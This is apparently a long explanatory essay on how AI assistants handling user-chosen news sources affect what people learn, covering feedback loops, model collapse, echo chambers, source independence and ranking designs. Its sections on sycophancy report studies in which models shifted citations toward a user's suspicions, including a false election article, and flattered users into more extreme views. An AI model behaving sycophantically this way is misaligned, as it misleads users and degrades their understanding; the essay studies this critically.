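The income loop would probably harm local papers most. In October 2026, Press Gazette reported that ChatGPT drew on local news for only 0.9% of local questions in the UK. When ChatGPT's search launched in 2024, a journalist at Poynter (2024) asked it what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. It linked to the *New York Post*, *The Sun*, *People* and two property blogs, but not to Florida's largest newspapers. That was one person's test of an early product, but in the much larger comparison by Aral and colleagues, AI results also linked less often to little-visited sites.

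When the default almost never uses a kind of source, users' choices can hardly make matters worse for it and may help a great deal. Suppose one in ten people who ask local questions has chosen a local paper, and that this gets the paper into half of their answers. If everyone else stays at 0.9%, the overall rate rises to

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 0.9\% \approx 5.8\%$$

which is more than six times the original figure. People in different towns would choose different papers, so the range across readers would widen too. The same click loop that can entrench a national favourite might then help a local paper keep the readers it gained.

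People do choose small outlets. By April 2026, Google's users had selected more than 200,000 sites, from small local publishers to global news organizations, according to Gadget Hacks. Like Google's other source counts, that figure doesn't show how many people chose each site. A preference can't help an outlet that has published nothing relevant to a search. It also can't help one whose owner has moved it into a folder on a larger site, because Google accepts only domains and subdomains. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May* that many media groups have merged their sites this way after years of advice about search rankings.

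### AI text that trains later models

The third loop works through training data and doesn't depend on clicks or visits. People publish text written by AI, and developers collect it from the web and train later models on it. A source that current assistants favour would then appear more often in later training text, which would also repeat its wording and omissions.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained models on the output of earlier models and found that they gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data. A simple example shows why. Suppose 1% of all texts on a subject express a minority view, and each new model learns from 200 texts drawn at random from the previous model's output. The chance that none of the 200 expresses that view is

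$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

Once a rare view is missing from one generation's text, it can't come back unless someone adds new text from outside. A view expressed in 20% of texts has almost no risk of disappearing this way. Repeated sampling therefore removes rare views first, even if the model has no preference against them.

How much error builds up when models train on earlier models' output depends heavily on whether developers keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the data in each generation to adding to it. In the paper's mathematical model, a simple linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If developers keep the original data and every later batch, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level. Developers do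 keep old text, so a complete collapse seems unlikely. But keeping old text can't supply reporting on a new event that no journalist covered.

Models of knowledge collapse add people's choices to this process. Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models a community whose members can each learn from the full range of knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that returns only the central part of it. The community's knowledge is the sum of what its members have recently learned. In Peterson's main simulation, public beliefs were 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount on AI knowledge than with no discount.

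In a rough version of the model, knowledge follows a bell curve and the AI returns only what lies within one standard deviation of the average, which leaves out the outer 32%. If 80% of people use the AI, only about 6% of what the community learns comes from that outer part. People later judge what is worth looking for by what they have seen, so they may underestimate the value of what is missing.

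Peterson's result depends on the AI staying close to the centre, the rarer knowledge being useful, and people being slow to notice its value. If they notice quickly, they will put in the full effort to find it, which limits the collapse. An assistant that searches could also break the first condition by finding an obscure page that its user would never have found.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe another route in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. Accurate personal advice from an AI saves them the effort, so shared knowledge stops growing. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort, shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person was well advised. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this outcome less likely. Like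 Peterson's model, this one shows what could happen under its assumptions but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Neither model includes lists of preferred sources, but Peterson's suggests a way to think about them. Choosing an outlet makes its material easier to reach, much as a discount makes a product cheaper. If most people choose mainstream outlets, they gain easier access to what they would have seen anyway, and rarer knowledge becomes relatively harder to reach. If they choose specialist journals or local papers, they gain easier access to knowledge that the assistant tends to omit by default.

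Parts of the training loop are well documented. AI text is already on the web and among the pages assistants cite, and the study of Chinese state media showed that widely copied text can change a model's answers. The experiment with invented shops found that training can also teach a model to prefer a name. But nobody has shown that text written by one model made its successor favour the same sources more strongly. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same collection of web pages, removing the AI-written ones for one copy, and compare which outlets each prefers. Detectors miss much AI text, so the comparison would probably understate any effect.

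## When is it reasonable to rely on a few trusted sources?

A doctor who needs to know whether two drugs are safe together has good reason to restrict an assistant's search to medical journals and drug regulators. A wider search would also return patient forums, supplement shops and outdated advice, which the doctor has no time to check. If a short list makes sense here, a narrow range of sources can't be harmful in itself.

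### Why everyone has to trust someone

People can't check most of what they believe. Nguyen points out that he gathered none of the evidence for climate change himself. He trusts science journalists, who trust the institutions that vouch for scientists. Even a climatologist depends on statisticians, chemists and the programmers of the analysis software. Patients can't judge a surgeon's skill, so they rely on licensing exams and peer review.

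In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham (2025) argue that people need groups that filter out some views. A chemistry department would teach very little if it reopened the basics whenever a student doubted them. The paper cites a 1944 American manual for wartime saboteurs, which recommended reopening settled decisions and referring everything to committees. Someone who refuses to take anything on trust could do similar damage with good intentions.

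Excluding poor sources can also make an answer more accurate. Suppose three medical sources are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. Their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If an assistant adds two websites that are each right 60% of the time and counts all five equally, that falls to 94.3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a trade-off in which a larger group can outvote more individual errors, but weaker members lower its average accuracy.

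A reader who knew how accurate each source was could avoid the loss by weighting the sources, without excluding any. With the best possible weights, the two websites could never overturn the medical majority, and accuracy would stay at 97.2%. But readers rarely know how accurate each source is, and the models described earlier gave extra weight to text just because it was repeated. Restricting the sources gives every excluded one a weight of zero, which is crude but requires much less knowledge.

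Reliable sources can still leave things out. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all excellent professors of aesthetics. They keep him well informed about opera and ballet, but he might not notice his country sliding into fascism. The doctor's list might similarly miss a side effect that patients have begun to discuss but no journal has reported.

The philosopher Meredith Sheeks argues that it is never rational to stay inside an epistemic bubble, even one that produces true beliefs. Carey and Ventham accept her point that people can't know whether a bubble is good without leaving it, at least for a while, but they deny that a responsible person has to test every bubble. By that standard, the doctor should look outside the list when a mistake would be serious, but needn't do so for every prescription.

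### How an echo chamber resists outside sources

Nguyen holds that outside views can burst an epistemic bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber, because disagreement can deepen its members' distrust of outsiders. Suppose a commentator warns listeners that the mainstream press will deny a story. When the press does deny it, the denial doesn't weaken the listeners' belief, because they expected it. The correct prediction also seems to justify more trust in the commentator. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this "evidential preemption".

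Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, the theory that a Washington pizza restaurant was the centre of a child trafficking ring. Edgar Welch, a member of a forum that promoted the theory, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Other forum members concluded that he was a paid actor.

A simple probability example shows why such a reaction need not involve faulty reasoning. Three readers each think a claim has a 20% chance of being true. They then see an outlet report that it is true, and revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking new evidence into account.

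| How the reader sees the outlet | Chance it would report the claim if true | Chance it would report the claim if false | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Says this whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Prefers to spread falsehoods | 50% | 90% | 12% |

All three readers apply the rule correctly. The second learns nothing from the report, and the third becomes more confident that the claim is false.

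Nguyen therefore doubts that people in echo chambers are always to blame. A teenager whose family and school belong to one may work hard to check new sources and still reject the good ones, because every check relies on beliefs learned at home. To escape, the teenager would have to suspend those beliefs and start again, trusting all sources equally at first. Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement, did something like this over several years. It began after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust.

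If Nguyen is right, an assistant that adds outside sources to an answer may not help people who distrust those sources, and may even harden their views. His argument also implies that studies of exposure alone can't rule out echo chambers. The finding that Google showed Republicans and Democrats much the same outlets is evidence against filter bubbles, but people in an echo chamber could see the same results and believe only some of them.

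### Objections to Nguyen

Carey and Ventham object that Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber covers nearly every group. For example, members of a local LGBT club share core beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and discredit people who reject them. Nguyen says that support for conversion therapy is enough for him to dismiss someone on any moral topic. He also accepts that an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most people. Distrust of outsiders can therefore be justified, but it is hard to tell when.

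According to Nguyen, echo chambers discredit outsiders for being outsiders, regardless of how reliable they are. This criterion works in principle, but someone inside the group may be unable to apply it. Carey and Ventham would drop the term "echo chamber" and ask narrower questions, such as when a particular source deserves trust. Their approach seems more useful for source preferences, since two people can choose the same list, one for good reasons and the other for bad ones.

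The evidence that exposure to outside sources fails is also weaker than Nguyen implies. He builds on a study of echo chambers around the radio host Rush Limbaugh and Fox News, but the Fox viewers in Broockman and Kalla's experiment did learn from CNN, even though they were committed viewers. Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that the roughly 800 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week and that 92% identified as Republican.

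Those who switched to CNN became more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Donald Trump. They also became less likely to believe that Fox would report negative things about Trump, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Outside news had changed how they saw a source they trusted, which an echo chamber should prevent. But their party identification and their views on race, climate change and policing didn't change.

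The conspiracy experiments described earlier also count against Nguyen's view, since facts and counterarguments from an AI reduced belief. But regular Fox viewers and people who believe one conspiracy theory don't necessarily distrust every outsider. Switching channels or discussing a theory at length is a much stronger intervention than adding a link to an answer. Exposure seems worth trying, but adding a few citations may be too small a change to test whether it works.

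### Why independence matters more than the count

Ten sources are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

In the simplest case, $n$ equally accurate sources each estimate a number, such as the size of a crowd. Their errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two sources have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has variance

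$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $m$ independent sources it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as good:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Sources consulted | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
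| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

If sources' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, any number of those sources is at most as informative as $1/\rho$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand sources are less informative than two independent ones. A reader with three independent outlets would therefore be better informed than an assistant that averaged those thousand.

Now suppose an assistant consults ten outlets, of which six reprint the same news-agency report and four do their own reporting. Of the 45 possible pairs of outlets, 15 share all their errors and the rest share none. The average correlation is one third, so an equal-weight average of the ten is worth only

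$$\frac{10}{1+9\times\frac{1}{3}} = 2.5$$

independent sources. If the assistant recognized the copies and counted the agency report once, it would have five. It could double the value of its sources without finding any new ones.

Reprinting a report can sometimes add evidence for it. Nguyen notes that the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey argue that agreement can carry weight even when people haven't reached it independently, provided they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. An editor who checks agency reports and rejects the doubtful ones adds some evidence by printing one, but a site that republishes everything automatically adds none.

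Outlets can also share errors without copying each other, for example when their reporters rely on the same police statement. *Jury Theorems* lists other shared causes of error, including concepts and methods. A reader choosing a short list should therefore ask where each outlet gets its information, which is harder to find out than who owns the outlet.

### What happens when a whole population shares its sources

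The best-known argument for the wisdom of crowds is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For example, if 101 people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time.

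Shared sources break the independence condition, even if nobody knows how anyone else voted. Suppose everyone uses the same source. On 80% of questions it is helpful, and each reader has a 70% chance of being right. On the other 20% it is misleading, and each reader has only a 30% chance. Readers are right 62% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right more than 99% of the time. With the shared source, the majority would be right only about 80% of the time. Adding more readers wouldn't help, because most readers are wrong whenever the source is misleading.

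The result improves if the population divides into three equal groups, each relying on a different source, and each source independently misleads on 20% of questions. A large majority is then wrong only when at least two sources mislead on the same question, which gives the same 89.6% accuracy as the first section's example of three independent sources. Each person still relies on just one source, so all the improvement comes from different groups using different sources.

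Condorcet's theorem still offers some support for relying on large groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced its independence condition with a more realistic one and found that large crowds can be wrong but do better than small groups. However, their result assumes that everyone is equally competent and, like Condorcet's, applies only to questions that have a correct answer.

### When less communication helps

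Shared information can also stop a community from gathering more. Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers deciding whether to test a new treatment in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. They put the chance that it beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it. The new treatment is better, but both get discouraging results, which has a 16% chance in his example.

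If all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Everyone then returns to the old treatment, so nobody gathers more evidence about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56% and she would have run another test, which might have corrected the mistake.

Zollman then simulated communities of up to about a dozen researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. The most reliable of the three main arrangements was a circle in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. Adding one researcher whose results everyone saw made the community less reliable, and letting everyone see everything made it less reliable still. But when the fully connected community found the right answer, it did so much faster.

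The benefit of limited communication depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the better treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, each gathered little data at a time, and the treatments differed very slightly. With other settings, it only slowed the researchers down.

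The model also concerns people who produce evidence through their own choices. Most news readers don't, because reporters will keep covering a war whatever a particular reader believes about it. Zollman's result therefore applies better to doctors choosing treatments, or journalists choosing leads to investigate, than to people reading the news. If most journalists asked the same assistant which leads looked promising, they might all abandon a good one.

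In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that no simple rule determines whether more connections are good or bad. Several experiments with people have found that limiting information can improve a group's performance on difficult search problems by keeping people from all trying the same thing. Models in which people average each other's opinions suggest that a few very well-connected members usually make a group less accurate, unless those members are also the most reliable. By that reasoning, a news outlet that dominates everyone's list does less harm if it became popular by being accurate.

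### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for variety in 2004. They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The solver (12, 4, 13), for instance, checks 12 places ahead, then 4, then 13, moving whenever it finds a higher value and stopping when none of the three helps. In a team, each solver starts where the previous one stopped.

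Hong and Page found that ten solvers picked at random did better together than the ten that had performed best alone. They attributed this to the best solvers resembling each other and so getting stuck in the same places. They also published a theorem to support the slogan "diversity trumps ability", and Page later wrote that this was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem is trivial once its errors are corrected. It assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, and that whenever one gets stuck short of the best answer, another can improve on it. A team containing every kind of solver must then succeed. The rival "high-ability" team consists of identical copies of the best solver, so it does no better than one copy. With six kinds of solver, she explains, the theorem amounts to comparing fifty random picks,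 which almost certainly include all six kinds, with fifty copies of the best one.

Thompson also reproduced the simulation, but disputed its meaning. By Hong and Page's measure, the random team in her example was more diverse than the team of best solvers (131 against 120). But teams she built with the greatest possible diversity did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Diversity by that measure therefore can't fully explain the random teams' success. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) extends her criticism to later work that relies on the theorem.

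A weaker version of the claim still holds. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to search more widely than experts when a problem has many tempting wrong answers and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. A varied list of sources may therefore be more useful for forecasting inflation than for working out a drug dose.

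Hong and Page's model also assumes that no solver ever makes the team's answer worse. News sources can make readers' beliefs less accurate, and readers can't always tell when this happens. The model supports adding a competent source that investigates what the others don't, but not adding a poor one just for variety.

### One person's list and everyone's

Relying on a few sources is reasonable for one person if they have a good record on the question and don't all depend on the same information. It becomes harmful for a population when nearly everyone relies on the same few and their mistakes can be corrected only if someone looks beyond them. Suppose thousands of doctors follow one excellent database, which wrongly ranks a new drug below an old one. Each doctor has good reason to trust it, but if none of them prescribes the new drug, they will never produce the evidence that could correct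 the ranking. Most of them could safely keep relying on the database as long as some researchers kept testing the new drug.

A list can also be bad for its owner but useful to everyone else. Someone who relies on one eccentric local paper may be poorly informed about most things but know about a scandal that every national outlet has missed. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found a similar effect in simulations. Grouping people with similar knowledge worked best in the long run because it preserved more variety across the population. Nguyen mentions the philosopher Paul Smart's related idea that individual stubbornness, normally a fault, can help a field such as academia explore every possibility.

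Others benefit from the eccentric reader's discovery only if the reader shares it and they take it seriously. If people with different lists of trusted sources have learned to distrust each other, readers as a whole still use a wide range of sources, but each group ignores what the others find.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory. That delay may be worth accepting when the evidence is ambiguous and a wrong consensus would be hard to reverse. But when a regulator recalls a contaminated drug, it is better for every doctor to get the same notice on the same day.

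## How can an assistant respect chosen sources without flattering the user?

The doctor who restricted a search to medical journals wanted to know whether two drugs were safe together. An assistant would serve that doctor badly if it looked for an article approving of the prescription because it remembered that the prescription had already been sent. "Use sources I trust" and "tell me I'm right" are different requests, but they are easy to confuse because a list of trusted outlets is also a good clue to what the user believes. Assistants already tend to tell users what those users believe or want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy.

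Models can respond quite differently to a user's preferred source than to a user's belief. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, the experiment that put publisher preferences in an assistant's memory, also tested notes about the user's outlook. Six models answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, choosing from the same ten articles each time. Nine were split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. A note that the user liked a certain publisher moved that publisher higher in the citations but didn't detectably increase citations of the false article.

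Another note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that note in memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The average rise across the six models was only 6 percentage points, and OpenAI's three models never cited such an article. Some answers may have cited the article to correct it. Still, citations shifted toward the user's suspicion even though the note named no source.

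A party label had a milder effect. When the note identified the user as a Republican, citations shifted right about as much as if one left-leaning source had been swapped for a right-leaning one in every five answers, though nobody in that test had asked for right-leaning sources. An assistant that kept the two requests separate would act on the named publisher and ignore the party and the suspicion when choosing what to cite.

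### Why users reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. People considered these chatbots unbiased and preferred them to chatbots that challenged their views. The chatbots' one-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them.

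Removing the praise wouldn't make a one-sided source list harmless. An assistant could write in a dry tone and still push people further into their existing views by reporting only the facts that suit them. It could also be friendly while reporting evidence they would rather not hear.

Whether users enjoy an answer matters because companies use ratings and repeat visits to decide how an assistant should behave. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about personal conflicts 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the assistant again 13% higher. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the published version of the study, in which a single sycophantic conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologize or resolve the conflict. Giving the answers a neutral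 tone made no difference.

People often choose flattery even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

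Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the objective version to be respectful but put accuracy before agreement. They told a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. The table shows how often each version still had the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. It also shows how often feedback on a piece of work became more positive when the user claimed to like the work. Ties don't count, so a version that ignored the claim would score about 50%. The last column comes from policy discussions with 200 people.

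| Version | Right answer after pushback | Warmer feedback on work the user liked | Discussions that left people less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 65.2% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 94.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 91.6% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 90.4% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. But the sycophantic versions scored no higher than the version with no instructions on respect, satisfaction or trust. A company would therefore gain little approval by making its assistant more flattering, but would lose some by removing the flattery it already has.

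The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so the experiment can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. All four versions changed people's opinions at about the same rate. The loss of confidence may be a good sign, since people often should become less sure when they learn of a strong counterargument. A company that kept whichever version of a source-preference feature its users liked best could still end up with the most flattering one.

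### Labels, tie-breakers and reserved places

The safest design leaves the answer's text unchanged and labels the user's chosen sources, as Google's feature originally did in AI answers. This can't flatter the user, but it does little for people who want their chosen newspaper's reporting in the answer itself. Labels can also give readers information they didn't ask for. In its search results, Google puts a "Highly Cited" badge on articles that many other stories have cited and indicates when an article refers to one of them, so readers can see that several outlets may depend on a single piece of reporting.

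A tie-breaker goes a little further and favours a chosen source only when two pages are about equally relevant. In the earlier example, outlets A to D competed with the user's preferred outlet, P. If the assistant treated scores within 0.03 of each other as equal, P's best page (0.76) would replace D's (0.78), but P's next page (0.74) would not replace C's (0.82). The answer would still cite four outlets.

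On a big news story, though, dozens of pages may be almost equally relevant, and the tie-breaker would decide nearly everything. A designer also can't rely on the model to apply a tie-breaker by itself. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, notes recording only that the user liked to read a publisher had the large effect described earlier, even though they contained no instructions. The ranking software would therefore have to enforce the margin.

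Another option is to reserve some places for sources that aren't on the list. If an answer has five links and two always go to other outlets, someone who listed a single newspaper would get an effective number of sources of 2.27 instead of 1. That widens the range per reader, but it can narrow the range across readers. Imagine ten people with ten different favourite outlets and no other sources. Their range across readers is 10. If the assistant now gives 40% of everyone's links to Reuters, the range per reader rises to 1.92, but the range across readers falls to

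$$\frac{1}{0.4^2 + 10 \times 0.06^2} \approx 5.1$$

This outcome is quite likely because models share latent preferences. Drawing each person's reserved links from the other nine people's favourites would avoid it and keep the range across readers at 10. A reserved share also doesn't necessarily bring in opposing views. In the Facebook experiment that reduced like-minded posts, sources that leaned neither way replaced more of those posts than opposing sources did.

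### Choosing pages that add something

An assistant can also avoid repetition directly. Maximal marginal relevance, a long-established formula in search research, picks pages one at a time and marks each candidate down for resembling the pages already picked. A candidate page $d$ gets the score

$$\lambda\,\text{Rel}(d) - (1-\lambda)\max_{s \in S}\,\text{Sim}(d,s)$$

where $\text{Rel}(d)$ is its relevance to the question, $S$ is the set of pages already picked, $\text{Sim}(d,s)$ is its similarity to one of them, and $\lambda$ is the weight on relevance. Suppose the weight is 0.7 and the assistant has already picked page A1.

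| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to A1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.346 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.465 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.350 |

B comes next because A2, though more relevant, mostly repeats A1. A2 would come next only if the weight on relevance were above about 0.84.

This formula can include a source preference as a bonus added to the scores of items from the user's favourite outlet. If A2 comes from that outlet, B still ranks higher as long as the bonus is below 0.119. Capping the bonus at 0.1 would let the preference decide between items with similar scores without letting the favourite outlet fill the answer with near-copies of one story.

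The formula can favor an irrelevant or mistaken page because it differs from the others. C, for example, is only half relevant but beats A2 because it resembles none of the other pages. The usual similarity measures also compare wording or topic, so two editorials that reach opposite conclusions about the same bill may look alike, while two that agree in different words may look unrelated. Comparing the pages' claims would suit this purpose better.

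### Broader searches and notices about what is missing

An assistant can broaden the user's question as well as the sources. Oleg Urminsky, whose experiments with Leung on slanted search terms were discussed earlier, describes a natural test of this in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026). Microsoft's Bing sometimes replaced a loaded question with a neutral one. For instance, when the researchers asked why nuclear energy is dangerous, Bing searched for its risks and benefits. On the topics where Bing did this, people's beliefs no longer depended on how the original question was slanted.

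A broader query can't do much for someone who restricts the search to anti-nuclear campaign groups. Broadening also helps only if the extra material is equally good. Urminsky gives the example of searching for where Barack Obama was born, where a broader query could fill the results with conspiracy theories.

When users insist on a restriction, the assistant can respect it and report what the restriction left out. It could search once with the list and once without, compare the claims in the two sets of pages, and add a sentence such as "Three outlets outside your list report that the minister has since resigned." This roughly doubles the amount of searching and works only if the assistant can recognize which differences matter.

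The wording and position of such a notice would matter too. As noted earlier, ChatGPT's answers to slanted questions shifted beliefs even though they mentioned the opposing view. Urminsky points out that this caveat came at the end, and that people seemed to respond to the weight of the evidence on each side. A notice should therefore give the missing claim and its source next to the statement it affects, rather than a standard line that "other sources may differ," which readers would soon ignore.

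Urminsky also proposes a button that lets people broaden their results. He expects few people to press it often, but thinks its presence would remind everyone else that no single set of results is the true one.

### Answers that map the disagreement

The options so far change which pages an assistant uses. Under Overton pluralism, the answer itself should present the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

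*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of Overton pluralism from Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguished it from steerable and distributional pluralism. A model with steerable pluralism can adopt a given perspective on request. A model with distributional pluralism expresses each view, over many answers, about as often as a population holds it. A user who lists preferred sources is asking for steering. An assistant that combined steering with Overton pluralism could draw most of its evidence and detail from the chosen outlets while still stating the views those outlets reject.

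Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure coverage, the share of viewpoints on a question that an answer represents:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints represented in the answer}}{\text{viewpoints in the Overton window}}$$

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each of them three of 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike. They counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of it was at least 4 out of 5.

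On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them, the wish for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (held by 5%), would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each view by the share of participants who hold it would raise the score to 0.66.

The models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. An answer representing just one group per question would have scored 0.17. On the weighted measure, the models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 that an answer satisfying only the largest group on each question would have scored. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised unweighted coverage to 0.69, so the models did not all omit the same views. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

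High coverage isn't enough, because a model could raise it by listing every opinion it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that people hold. If an answer lists five views and four of them are among the six that people hold, its coverage is 67% and its validity is 80%. Adding ten invented views would leave coverage at 67% but cut validity to 27%.

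Training models with rewards for covering more perspectives seems to help. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained this way scored higher on coverage and accuracy than models simply told to cover several views. They also outscored Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several models. But other language models did the scoring, which is weaker evidence than ratings from people who hold the views.

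Sycophancy can undo these gains. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs. A reviewer objected that the method mostly ignores how many people hold each view, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should decide which views to cover before it considers the user's opinions.

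### Common ground and fragmentation

Bridging-based ranking favours material approved by people who usually disagree with each other. The social network X uses a version of it to choose which user-written fact-checks to show. Suppose 90% of left-wing readers and 30% of right-wing readers approve of one article, while 55% of each group approve of another. The first has the higher average, 60% against 55%, but a bridging system would rank the second higher.

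An assistant could use bridging scores to fill the reserved places in an answer, since readers might be more willing to accept an outside source that people on their own side also trust. But a true report that one side rejects would score badly, and if every assistant used the same scores, everyone would get the same few broadly acceptable outlets.

Researchers who design news recommenders have developed measures that can detect this. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) derived five measures of diversity from theories of democracy, and a later framework, RADio, turned them into scores from 0 to 1. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) explains three that suit source lists especially well. Fragmentation measures how much selections differ between readers. Representation compares the viewpoints in a selection with those in everything available, and alternative voices compares the selection's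 viewpoints with what the reader has read before.

None of these scores is good or bad in itself. Very high fragmentation means readers share almost nothing, which is the worry about filter bubbles. Zero fragmentation means everyone gets the same selection, which could be a monoculture. The right level depends on what one thinks democracy needs, such as a common public debate or protection for unusual voices. Once designers have chosen a level, they can at least aim for it. A news recommender described in *D-RDW* (2025) achieved top scores on almost all the RADio measures.

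### A swap test

A swap test would use the pairs of accounts proposed earlier, which differ only in their chosen sources, to check whether an assistant distinguishes between the two requests. Citations and emphasis may differ between the accounts, but settled facts should be the same. For example, an assistant should give the same election date to someone who listed *The Guardian* as to someone who listed the *Daily Mail*.

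An auditor would also need pairs of accounts with identical lists, to measure the ordinary variation between runs. If accounts with identical lists contradict each other on 3% of settled facts and accounts with different lists do so on 4%, the lists probably aren't the cause. A rate of 12% for accounts with different lists would be a clear failure. The test must also count omissions. Even an answer that includes the right fact may mislead readers if, for example, it says that a vaccine is safe only in its last line, after nine paragraphs of doubts.

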